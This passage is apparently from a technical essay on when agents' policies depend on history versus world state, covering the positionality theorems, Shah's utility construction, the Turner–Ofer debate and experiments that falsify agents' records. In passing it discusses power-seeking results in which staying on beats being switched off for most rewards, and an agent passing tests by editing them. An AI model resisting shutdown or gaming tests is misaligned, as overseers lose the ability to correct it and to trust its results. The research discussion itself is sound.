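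The training signal is equally weak. In an ordinary policy gradient with a tabular policy, the update to each entry is proportional to how often the agent reaches that state. A history that occurs once in 10,000 runs therefore receives an expected update 10,000 times smaller than one that occurs in every run, if the action probabilities and advantages are the same. Müller and Cayci's idealised natural gradient removes this factor, so it corrects rare and common histories at the same rate. But it needs the exact advantage of each action after the rare history, which an agent learning from experience can estimate only by reaching that history.

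The KL penalty doesn't solve this problem either. The penalised objective's optimum, π*, specifies a policy after every history, however rare, but a policy π that differs from π* only after the phrase scores only 0.0001 × β × KL(π ‖ π*) lower, where the divergence is for the choices after the phrase.

### Whether shared weights favour ignoring the history

A defender of the theorems can reply that tables are a misleading model of neural networks. A network would need a lot of capacity to learn a separate response to each of ten thousand histories, while "take A" is one rule that covers them all. If training favours simple rules, it might select a positional policy even though the reward doesn't require one.

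Suppose the agent uses shared weights u and v to give each choice a score of u + vx, where x is 1 for the front door and −1 for the side door, and takes A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−score)). With u ≈ 0.27 and v ≈ 1.12, it takes A with probability 0.8 for the front door and 0.3 for the side door. The weight u applies to both doors, and v determines how strongly the agent responds to the difference between them. If x is 0 for the back door, the agent initially takes A there with probability 0.57.

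If A is worth more than B, the first policy-gradient update increases u 15 times as much as it increases v. This also makes the agent more likely to take A after the back door, even though it has never used that door. Later, when the agent almost always takes A after the front door, most of its remaining errors occur after the side door, and the updates begin to reduce v. In this example, shared weights support the defender's reply.

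But if the prizes are equally good, the expected return is the same for all values of u and v, so its gradient is zero and neither weight changes. The same is true of any architecture, because a weight change that affects only the choice between the prizes can't affect the return. Weight sharing alone therefore doesn't remove an existing response to irrelevant history.

Something else would have to change v. Many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. In the example, weight decay would slowly bring both u and v to zero, and the agent would toss a fair coin after either door. Training on other tasks could also change the response if those tasks use the same weights. A KL penalty that covers the two-door task works against both effects because it favours the reference policy's odds.

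It is also unclear which policy is simplest for a given network. An agent that repeatedly chooses between equally good tools could follow the rule "use the same tool as last time". This rule depends on the history, but copying the tool's name from context may be easier for a network than working out the world state and applying a fixed preference. For a pretrained model, keeping the current policy may be simplest, even if that policy would take a long time to describe.

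Razin and colleagues give a reason not to assume that training minimises a familiar measure of complexity. For some supervised learning problems, gradient descent is known to find the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. In Razin and colleagues' control problem, the optimal controller with the smallest sum does nothing in the uncovered directions. In the system that moved through all the coordinates, policy gradient found a different controller and did better from unseen initial states as a result. They leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure.

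An experiment could separate these accounts. It would need an environment that records the world state and in which different histories lead to the same state, with options known to be equally good. The experimenter would measure the log-odds of each option for each history, before and after training. If training preserves the reference odds, the difference in log-odds between histories should stay the same, but if it favours policies that ignore irrelevant history, the difference should shrink towards zero.

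A small version of this experiment could use Shenfeld and colleagues' digit task. During pretraining, a coloured border could indicate which even digit the network should name, and reinforcement learning could then reward any even digit for an even image. The test is whether the border still affects which digit the network names afterwards. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of weight decay, with and without a KL penalty, would show whether either changes the result. Adding a small value gap would test the predicted change in the odds. Testing with border colours absent from training would show whether the network also ignores irrelevant information it has never seen.

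## What can be concluded when the objective is unknown

The calculations so far start from known rewards, but someone observing a deployed agent usually knows only how it behaves. If its choices vary with its history, the agent may value something about the past, or it may regard its options as equally good. The observer can't use the positionality theorems to tell which explanation is right, because identifying a sufficient summary of the history requires knowing what the reward depends on.

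### A bonus for matching the door

Suppose the agent in the two-door example also receives a bonus m, or a penalty if m is negative, when its prize matches its door (A after the front door, B after the side door). After the front door, A is worth a + m and B is worth b. After the side door, A is worth a and B is worth b + m.

Let a be 1 and b be 0.8. With a bonus of 0.3, the agent should take A after the front door (1.3 against 0.8) and B after the side door (1.1 against 1). With a bonus of 0.1, it should take A after both doors, since after the side door B is worth only 0.9 and A is worth 1. Here "in the room" is still not a sufficient summary, because the expected reward for each prize depends on the door. But a policy that uses only this summary is optimal, so an agent can sometimes do equally well with less than a sufficient summary.

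Write d for a − b. Each policy is optimal under exactly these conditions:

| Policy | Optimal when |
|---|---|
| Always A | d ≥ m and d ≥ −m |
| Always B | −d ≥ m and −d ≥ −m |
| A from the front, B from the side | m ≥ d and m ≥ −d |
| B from the front, A from the side | −m ≥ d and −m ≥ −d |

The table covers every possible reward for the choice in the room. Only the advantage of A over B after each door affects the choice. If that advantage is x after the front door and y after the side door, setting d = (x + y)/2 and m = (x − y)/2 reproduces both values.

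Suppose an observer sees "A from the front, B from the side" and assumes the agent is optimal. The observer can conclude that the bonus is at least as large as the difference in value between the prizes. There could be a large bonus and unequal prizes, or no bonus and equal prizes. Likewise, an agent that always takes A may still care about the door, as long as it cares more about the prize.

An observer who already knows that m is zero can conclude much more from the observation, namely that the prizes are equally valuable, as in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem.

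### A utility function for every policy

Without any restriction, an observer can explain every deterministic policy as optimal. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a simple construction to show this. Take any deterministic policy π, which may use the whole history, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, and π is optimal. A policy that departs from π with probability q at step t loses qγᵗ at that step and can't recover it later, so any other optimal policy agrees with π after every history that π reaches.

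The construction needs a correction if a run can end early. Suppose π switches the agent off at the first step, but keeps it on at every later step if it is still running. Following π earns 1 and then nothing. With γ = 0.9, an agent that departs from π once and follows it from then on earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Setting the utility to zero at every step after the first departure fixes this, because departing then earns nothing and π is again optimal.

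When objectives are defined over histories, every deterministic policy is therefore optimal for some objective. A policy that randomises can also be optimal, if U gives 1 to every action it sometimes takes, but other policies are then optimal for the same U.

A constant reward also makes every policy optimal, even if rewards may depend only on world states and actions. Shah's construction does more, because the only other optimal policies are those that differ from π only after histories π never reaches. Rewards that depend only on world states and actions can allow history dependence but never require it. If an optimal policy chooses different actions after two histories ending in the same state, both actions must be optimal in that state, so a policy that swapped them would also be optimal.

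Shah criticised the inference from "this agent maximises expected utility" to "this agent pursues goals". His examples include a robot that twitches constantly and an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A. Both maximise some utility function, although neither seems to have a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly points out that, whatever an agent has done in a single run, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

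Such an explanation is weak because U contains a complete copy of the policy. With two actions, a deterministic policy and Shah's utility function each take one yes-or-no entry per history to write down. The observer has to know every choice before constructing U, so U can't be used to predict any of them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but replies that an agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed if modelling it as a utility maximiser is a good idea. One way to make this precise is to ask whether the description of the objective is shorter than that of the behaviour it explains.

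Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also considers a twitching agent that cares about whole histories, but disputes Shah's conclusion and argues that coherence arguments still push agents towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a push would make some objectives more likely than others, which could justify restricting the objectives considered. But if every objective over histories remains possible, optimality would still not rule out any policy.

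### Turner and Ofer on adding a log

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with a commenter who writes as Ofer about how to justify such a restriction. Turner had proved theorems about which actions are optimal for most reward functions. In many environments where an agent can be switched off, staying on is optimal for most reward functions because it leaves more outcomes available.

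Ofer objected that adding a log of the agent's actions to the state unrolls any such process. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes Ofer's example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, the process becomes a tree, much like the history-augmented process, and the tendency to stay on disappears.

To see why, suppose an agent first chooses between switching off and staying on, and then presses "left" or "right" twice. If it stays on, the four possible sequences of presses lead to four different final world states. If it switches off, the presses have no effect, so there is only one final world state. Now give each final state a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution:

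| What receives its own random reward | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|
| Each final world state, with no log | 1/5 |
| Each combination of final world state and log | 1/2 |
| Each final world state, with a log that the reward ignores | 1/5 |

In the second row, the four sequences of useless presses count as four final states, so switching off has as many chances of leading to the highest reward as staying on.

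Turner accepted that the tendency disappears for arbitrary rewards in the unrolled process. He answered with the point made in the third row, that rewards carried over from the original process depend only on the world state, which strongly restricts rewards in the unrolled one. The original conclusions still hold under that restriction.

He added that when rewards depend on the log, it is easy to favour any sequence of actions by giving a reward of 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. He challenged Ofer to do the same using only world states, by writing a reward for the game Pac-Man under which an optimal policy starts by circling the level anticlockwise. Turner granted that such rewards exist but thought they were harder to specify.

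Ofer regarded the log as an ordinary, small part of the world, like a security camera recording. A reward that uses it is still a function of the current state. Even without a log, a detailed enough world state may reveal every past action. This happens when the dynamics are deterministic and reversible, unless two actions have the same effect. Requiring rewards to depend only on the world state therefore doesn't always prevent them from depending on the past. Ofer instead proposed a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to reward functions with short descriptions. Most functions that assign separate values to all possible logs have very long descriptions, so they would receive little weight.

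Turner replied that many short descriptions also use the log, such as "The log begins with left, left." He added that the log differs from a camera because a destroyed agent can no longer affect what a camera records, while the log keeps listing the agent's choices even though they have no effect. In the example above, the chance would return to 1/5 if the log stopped when the agent switched off. Ofer answered that one could instead imagine a robot locked in a box, with something outside still recording its choices.

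By the end, Turner and Ofer agreed that arbitrary objectives over the unrolled states favour no particular behaviour. Turner also accepted that a simplicity prior might roughly describe the objectives people give to agents. They still disagreed about whether the log should be treated separately. Turner thought that the split between action history and world state explains why the tendency disappears when rewards may use both. Ofer thought that a log in a large world should hardly affect which objectives are likely, and that the difficulty of writing a particular reward was irrelevant.

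Suppose an observer gives probability w to the objectives in the second row of the table and 1 − w to those in the third. The chance that switching off is best is then 0.2 + 0.3w. Turner and Ofer both have reasons to expect a small w in practice, but neither the dynamics nor a positionality theorem determines w.

Turner also argues that observers can't choose the states. The agent's design determines what the policy receives as input, and the task determines what input follows each action. If the next input depends only on the current input and action, the inputs are the states. By this test, the states of a transformer agent with an untruncated context are its contexts, which form a tree. For such an agent, the test gives no reason to restrict objectives to the world state, so that reason has to come from elsewhere, such as how the developers compute the reward.

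### What history dependence reveals

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo distinguishes preferences over states, which don't refer to past events, from preferences over whole trajectories, which can make what the agent wants next depend on the past in any way. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident these definitions were useful, although he stood by the broad argument. The definitions are still a convenient way to separate an agent's memory from its objective.

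Ngo gives the example of a traveller with intransitive preferences who keeps paying to go from city A to city B, from B to C and from C back to A. If the objective is a value for each day in a city, minus the fares, the traveller would do better to stay in the best city. If the traveller values complete tours, the trips can be worth the fares. This second objective depends on where the traveller has been, but the traveller doesn't need to remember that, because the rule "go to the next city" uses only the current city.

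Behaviour and objective can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Objective over world states | Objective over histories |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless behaviour | An agent always takes prize A because it is worth more | A traveller always goes to the next city because complete tours are valuable |
| History-dependent behaviour | An agent takes A from the front and B from the side, although the prizes are equally good | An agent makes the same choices to earn a bonus for matching door and prize |

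The two agents in the bottom row follow the same policy, so an experimenter can't distinguish them by watching more runs of the same task, but could by changing the rewards. If the experimenter adds a reward for taking A after the side door, an optimal agent that was indifferent switches to A, however small the reward. An agent with equally good prizes and a matching bonus of 0.3 switches only when the added reward exceeds 0.3.

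This test is less conclusive for trained agents. An agent trained with a KL penalty may keep taking B after the side door because its reference policy did, not because it receives a bonus for B.

When an agent acts differently after two histories that end in the same world state, at least one of these claims must be false:

1. Both choices are optimal.
2. The agent can tell which world state it is in.
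3. Its objective is a discounted sum of rewards for world states and actions.
4. The state has only one best action.

An observer who is sure of any three of the assumptions can reject the fourth. Otherwise, the agent's use of its history could mean that it is making a mistake, inferring something it can't see, valuing the past, or choosing between ties. Memoryless behaviour reveals even less about the objective, as the traveller example shows.

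### Rewards computed on transcripts

Developers who train a language model know more than an outside observer because they choose the reward. They often compute it once, from the transcript of a whole run or from the final state of the environment. A reward for a whole transcript can depend on every earlier step, as Shah's utility function does. Whether it makes the past relevant to the next action depends on the particular reward function.

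The simplest case is a reward from software tests run on the final files. Two runs that end with the same files, in the same test environment, have the same expected reward, even if the tests sometimes fail at random. This also holds if the agent passed by editing the tests, since the edited tests are part of the final state. A reward that depends only on the final state can therefore still favour a state that the developers don't want.

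Rewards that do depend on earlier steps may still leave the best next action unchanged. Let h and h′ be two histories that end in the same world state, and let x be any continuation. Suppose there are numbers k > 0 and c, which may depend on h and h′ but not on x, such that

R(h, x) = k R(h′, x) + c.

Both histories end in the same world state, so any way of continuing produces each x with the same probability after h as after h′. The expected reward of continuing that way after h is k times its expected reward after h′, plus c, so the same ways of continuing are best after both histories. If this holds for every such pair of histories, the agent can forget how it reached the state without losing any expected reward.

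The condition separates some rewards that look alike. Assume that a run has no other limit on its length:

| Reward | Can the past change the best continuation? |
|---|---|
| 1 if the tests pass | No |
| 1 if the tests pass, minus 0.01 for each tool call | No, because earlier calls subtract a fixed amount |
| 1 if the tests pass, multiplied by 0.99 for each tool call | No, because earlier calls multiply every outcome by the same factor |
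| 1 if the tests pass within 20 tool calls | Yes, unless the state includes the number of calls |

Under the last rule, an agent with two calls left might do best to try a quick repair, while one with fifteen left should first investigate the fault.

A rule against cheating gives a different result. Suppose the reward is 1 if the tests pass and the agent has never opened a file containing the answers, and 0 otherwise. Once it has opened the file, every continuation earns 0, so k would have to be zero. Some memoryless policy is still optimal, because continuing as if nothing had happened is as good as anything else. Abandoning the task or deleting the files would be equally good, so the reward no longer gives the agent any reason to behave well after the violation.

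If the server records each file access, that rule also becomes a function of the final world state, because the access log is part of that state. Real computer systems often contain such logs, so Ofer's point matters in practice. But developers who can inspect the reward code don't need a simplicity prior, because they can check whether the code reads the log. If it reads only the test results, the training reward satisfies Turner's restriction even though the log exists.

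A human rater's view of a conversation can rarely be reduced to the final state this simply. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to explain a technical term. If it hasn't explained the term yet, the rater would give 8 points to a reply that explains it and 5 to one that doesn't. If it has, the rater would give 6 points to a reply that explains the term again and 8 to one that doesn't. The earlier explanation reverses the rater's preference, so no positive k can satisfy the condition, and the best action depends on the past, as it does with the matching bonus.

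A defender of the theorems could include the user's knowledge in the world state. "The user knows the term" may then replace the earlier conversation, if the rater cares only about what the user understands. If the rater also judges the text itself, for instance by penalizing a contradiction or a broken promise, the state must also include the earlier statements and promises that later replies could conflict with. It can still omit differences between conversations that affect neither the rating nor the rest of the conversation.

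Developers often replace the rater with a reward model, a network trained to predict ratings. Such a network may give slightly different scores to transcripts that a person would rate equally, so it can break ties based on irrelevant history. With a KL penalty, a tiny difference in score has little effect. For example, a gap of 0.001 with β = 0.1 changes the odds between two actions by about 1 per cent. Without a penalty, an exactly optimal policy would always take the action with the higher score, however small the gap.

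Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument about coherent agents Shah had criticised, replied that training on later outcomes would eliminate preferences for histories that run in circles. This is plausible where the reward penalises the time or money spent circling. If each tool call lowers the reward by 0.01, a detour of ten calls lowers it by 0.1. But a reward for outcomes doesn't discourage history dependence that doesn't lower the reward.

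The agent's own objective may also differ from the training reward. Turner has since called it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals, because in training they mainly determine how the weights change. A developer who has confirmed that the reward depends only on the final files knows that the reward didn't require the agent to respond to irrelevant history. If the agent responds to it anyway, the developer still doesn't know whether the agent is indifferent between its options or has come to prefer some histories to others.

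## Experiments that change the history while the world stays the same

An experimenter can stop an agent halfway through a task, save its files and databases, and restart it several times from that saved state, each time with a different account of the past in its context. An agent with a positional policy over world states would choose each action with the same probability whichever account it was given. If the probabilities differ, the agent is responding to something other than the world state. This tests history dependence directly, because the experimenter doesn't need to know the agent's training or objective. Ordinary runs are weaker evidence, since runs with different histories usually also reach different world states.

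The agent's *record* is the account it sees of past actions and results. A record can be wrong about the world, and some of the experiments below use deliberately falsified records.

### Three explanations of history dependence

An agent may act differently after two histories that end in the same world state because it values the past. The scores in these experiments give it no reason to, since they depend only on what the agent achieves from then on. Three other explanations matter here:

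| Explanation | Does the history change the score? | Would the choices still differ if the agent saw the whole world state? |
|---|---|---|
| The history is evidence about a world the agent can't see | Yes: true records tend to raise it and false ones to lower it | No |
| The actions are tied | No | Possibly |
| The agent errs | Yes, if the errors after one history cost more than those after the other | Possibly |

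A difference in average score shows that ties can't be the whole explanation. Every copy of the agent starts from the same world with the same number of steps left, so they all have the same highest achievable expected score. If the copies with one record score lower on average, they must be choosing some actions with a positive value gap. Equal average scores don't show that ties are the whole explanation, because two copies can earn the same score by taking quite different actions.

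We can't tell from scores alone whether an agent is responding to evidence or making an error. We also need to know what it could have worked out from its context or checked in the world.

### A receipt that contradicts the database

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, ran two experiments of this kind. In one, they had a GPT-5.5 agent work in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications that an agent operates by writing Python code. They froze the run right after the agent first changed some application data, for example by creating an email draft.

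They then varied two things independently. They either kept the change in the database or restored the database to its earlier state. The record contained either the original receipt for a successful operation or an error message reporting that no data had changed. In each world, one of the two receipts was therefore true and the other false. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task for up to 30 steps. With 65 families of tasks, two models and two repetitions, this gave 1,040 runs. The agents completed the whole task at these rates:

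| State of the database | Success receipt | Failure receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

Each row compares two histories in the same world. The success receipt lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points when the change was missing (95 per cent interval 10 to 25) and raised it by 10 points when the change was present (3 to 18). Ties can't explain either difference. Agents did better with the true receipt in both worlds, as we would expect if they used the record as evidence.

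Each column compares two worlds with the same context. The agent's first action therefore has the same probabilities in both, and its behaviour can differ only after it observes something new. With the success receipt, the agents resent the original request in 53 per cent of runs when the change was missing and in 10 per cent when it was present. This suggests that they often discovered that the change was missing.

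In 40 of the task families, the original step had added a row to the database. When the receipt falsely showed that this step had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact copy of the row in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent when the receipt was true. GPT-5.5 did so in 19 and 11 per cent of runs respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't show whether trusting a false receipt was a reasonable inference or a failure to check. The agents could have queried the database first, and they usually had enough steps to do so, since only 4 of the 1,040 runs reached the limit. But receipts in AppWorld are normally reliable, and all 72 changes reported as successful in the original runs had taken effect. If receipts were just as reliable in training, an agent that trusted them would have succeeded as often as one that checked, and both habits would have earned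 the same reward. The two habits lead to different results only when an experimenter falsifies a receipt, so that tie in reward doesn't arise within the experiment.

Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. The table gives the effect of the success receipt relative to the failure receipt, in percentage points, using all the task families that each model completed:

| Model | Change missing | Change present | Difference between the effects |
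|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −43.9 | +16.2 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | −41.5 | +18.5 | 60.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | −28.6 | +15.1 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −26.2 | +13.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −14.6 | +9.2 | 23.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −7.7 | +7.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | −10.0 | +5.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.5 | +3.1 | 1.5 |

The difference in the last column is distinguishable from zero at the 97.5 per cent level for six of the eight models, and at the 95 per cent level for every model except GPT-4o mini. That model repeated the original request in more than half its runs in each of the four conditions, which is consistent with receipts having no effect on its behavior. The models' general success rates on these tasks also differ, so the table can't be used to rank how easily records mislead them.

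Pakhomov and colleagues warn that the two receipts differ in content as well as truth. Only the failure receipt includes a note that no data changed, and a success receipt may include a useful identifier, such as the number of the new draft. All the models except GPT-5.5 also continued work that another model had started. The preregistered analysis script never ran because of a technical fault. A replacement followed the same written plan, and a second, independent implementation reproduced its results.

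### One correct value, two ways of recording it

The other experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent queries tools to find the right entries for the empty slots of a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 frozen states in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continue from every state with four versions of the record, for a total of 2,552 runs.

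The grid always contained the wrong value at the start. The score, called *recovery*, is the share of the next few unfinished slots that hold the right value at the end. These slots included the one with the mistake in 272 of the 319 states.

| Record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a true note identifying the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
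| Falsified, so that the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two records both contain the correct value, but one raised recovery and the other lowered it. An agent that only copied correct values from its context would have done better with the falsified record than with the original record, which contains the wrong value.

Evidence explains part of this. The true note identifies a slot that needs work, and 11.6 of the 15.2 points it gained over the empty note came from that slot. The falsified record makes the same slot look finished, but only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost with that record came from that slot. The other 4.1 came from slots that the edit didn't describe, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this loss.

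In another experiment, they corrected the grid itself, so that the rewritten record was true and the original was out of date. GPT-5.5 scored 5.5 points lower with the true record than with the outdated one, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.5 points lower. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. If the record mattered only as evidence about the grid, both GPT models should have scored at least as well with the true version. But only one call and its receipt were changed, so perhaps the mismatch between the edited call and the reasoning around it disrupted the models' work.

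The empty note comes closest to testing the effect of irrelevant history. It changed recovery by 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.3. The agents may still have acted differently with the note, because they could have filled the slots in a different order and earned the same score.

In a separate AppWorld experiment, a similar note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 points (2.4 to 12.1). The note contained no evidence about the database, and a tie can't change the success rate, so this result points to error. However, Sonnet 5 is only one of three models tested, and the interval doesn't account for the number of comparisons.

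The true note and the falsified record also differ in more than truth, which weakens the comparison. The note appears as a message from the user at the end of the record and leaves the original mistake visible, whereas the falsified value appears in the agent's own earlier call. Pakhomov and colleagues say that they would need a false note and a true edit of the original call to separate the effect of truth from the effects of these other differences.

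Agents also used all 24 permitted steps more often with the falsified record (80 per cent of runs) than with the true note (60 per cent). The step limit doesn't seem to have created the result, however. The gap between the two edits' effects was 26 points after six steps, when almost all runs were still going, and 22 at the end.

Because the experimenters chose the states and wrote the edits, the results don't show how often such contradictions arise in use. The contradictions do arise without interference, though. In the runs that supplied the frozen states, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of those tasks the grid held a wrong value that the agent had entered and a receipt had confirmed.

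### When the context already determines the answer

An experimenter can rule out the evidence explanation by putting everything relevant in the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 words a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The context contained the dictionary and all the earlier words, so nothing relevant was hidden. Each turn had only one correct answer, which excludes ties.

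Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. To find out why accuracy declined, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Context length can't explain the drop, because the histories were all the same length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters each (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model) were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too did worse as the number of errors rose.

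The accuracy measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that repaired an earlier mistake would therefore wrongly be marked as making a new one. Such repairs are unlikely to explain much of the decline, because without written reasoning even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn.

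Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is pretraining, in which a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way. A text full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum. On this account, the history is still evidence, but about what kind of text the model is continuing, which leads to an error when someone wants the right total.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training may have taught the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or the models may have processed each turn afresh because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found no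 references to earlier answers.

Simply asking a model to reason didn't have the same effect. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps still did worse after histories with more errors, although for this test the experimenters had to invent flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers. The success of the Qwen3 models suggests that training can remove a harmful response to history, but it doesn't show that training would remove a harmless one, because correct sums earn more reward than wrong ones, while tied actions earn the same.

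Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied a task in which the agent has to work out the current state from past events. The agent must archive the unlocked log files in a small file system without touching the locked ones. The first observation gives each file's lock setting. Later messages report that a file's lock has switched, but not its new setting. The history always determines which files are locked, since the agent only has to combine the starting settings with the later switches.

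Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file without reasoning, but in at most 2.3 per cent when it reasoned before each command, even when the software deleted all earlier reasoning. So having enough information in the context didn't ensure that the model used it.

A further test used 75 histories in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. The experimenters added an announcement that the file's lock had switched. With the old notes still in the context, the model without reasoning moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases. It moved it in 10 when the experimenters removed the notes but kept every observation and command.

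Both versions describe the same world and contain enough information to identify the locked files. Moving a locked file breaks the task's rule, so the choices aren't tied. This rules out missing information and ties as explanations, which leaves error.

The notes were useful while they remained true. In 75 other cases, where the model had correctly noted that a file was locked, keeping the notes reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from such a note, because it could infer from the events that the file was locked. For a model that can do only limited computation before it acts, a redundant note can save work or mislead. Reasoning at the time of the decision made the model more responsive to new events, but with its old notes in the context, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases.

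Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the models reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different setting. The models acted on this reasoning even when it contradicted their own history.

### Repeating a call

The next two experiments test whether an agent repeats an action already in its record. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan measured the probability that a model in a simulated office would write a faulty tool call, such as one without a required argument. Gumaan then added that call and the resulting error message to the context and measured the probability again. The faulty call does nothing, so the office should be in the same state both times.

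Among four possible calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models always chose the most likely next token, they would never have written the faulty call beforehand but would have repeated it exactly in 19 per cent of cases afterwards. The rate varied widely between models, and two of the six never repeated the call exactly.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. The call and this acknowledgement alone produced 83 per cent of the effect, so the models seem mainly to have copied text already in the context. The error message is evidence against repeating the call, so the evidence explanation predicts the opposite result. Repeating the failed call also wastes a step that could have been used for the correct one, so the two calls aren't equally good if steps are limited.

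In complete runs, deleting the failed call made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, with no change in task success. The model had chosen the failed call itself in these runs, and deleting it restored the context that had led to that choice. In the first test, by contrast, Gumaan had constructed the faulty calls, and the models wouldn't have chosen them unprompted.

A deterministic positional policy would also repeat a call that changes nothing, for the same reason a memoryless policy kept entering the wrong arm in ForkWorld. This doesn't contradict the standard theorem, because an optimal policy wouldn't choose a useless call. But it shows why an imperfect agent may benefit from remembering its failures even if it can see the whole world state.

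In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) started with 300 histories that software had already shortened, all from the model Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, where agents solve tasks through long sequences of tool calls. They either kept or removed the record of the latest completed call and its result, then sampled the next action eight times for each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it.

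This large difference may not reflect an error. In one CodeGym task, the agent searches a grid for online servers and learns each location only from the tool's reply. If someone deletes the reply, searching again is sensible. The design can't rule out the evidence explanation, because the deleted text may contain something the agent needs and can't otherwise see.

In 29.0 per cent of the same model's runs with a full history, it repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and received the same result. Missing evidence can't explain these repeats, since the result was already in the context. But some of them could have been as good as any other action, because an extra call doesn't lower the chance of success if the agent has steps to spare.

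Chen and colleagues then trained the model to avoid such loops when software shortens its history. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. Many of the loops may therefore have wasted time without causing the model to fail. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the same method raised success from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, which suggests that some of its loops did cause failures. The training could also have changed the models in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the loops.

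### A test with the whole state in view

The missing test would show the agent the whole world state in its current observation and change only the past. One could adapt the AppWorld experiment by restoring the database and then printing, at the end of the context, all the data relevant to the task and the number of steps left. The true or false receipt would remain earlier in the context.

If receipts matter only as evidence about the database, printing the database state should eliminate the losses of 17 and 10 points from a false receipt. If the agent still created a second copy of an email draft that it could see in the printed data, it would be making an error. Runs without any receipt would show whether the agent can use the printed data at all. Unlike a learned summary, the printed state would not replace the full history.

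The experimenter should also measure the agent's choices between options of known value, as in the experiment on training proposed earlier. Suppose the agent chooses between two email templates. If the receipt affects the choice only when the templates are equally good, ties are enough to explain the effect. If the receipt also leads the agent to choose the worse one when they differ, the agent is making a mistake.

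In one condition of their study, Mouseli and Moayedi showed the model an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before it chose a command. The table didn't reproduce the benefit of the model's own reasoning, so a model that is shown the state won't necessarily act on it correctly. But the experiment compared this table with other text placed after the same history. Testing whether the history itself changes the model's choice would require putting the same table after different histories.

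A small remaining effect would be hard to detect. If success rates are near 50 per cent and the runs are independent, an experimenter needs about 1,600 runs with each receipt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The AppWorld experiment had 260 runs for each combination of receipt and world. Starting both versions from the same saved states could reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the variation between tasks would cancel out.

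## Experiments that replace the history with a smaller state

If a smaller state is a sufficient summary of the history, an agent that sees only that state can achieve the same best return as one that sees the whole history. Several experiments have compared how well agents learn from each, and some found very large differences, so the choice between the two descriptions isn't only a matter of wording.

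### A lock with ten positions

Yuan and Xie begin with a ten-position combination lock. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal. Two small neural networks learned the task with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. One network received the current position, and the other received the list of all its earlier actions.

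The network given the position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one given its history still failed to reach the goal after 800,000.

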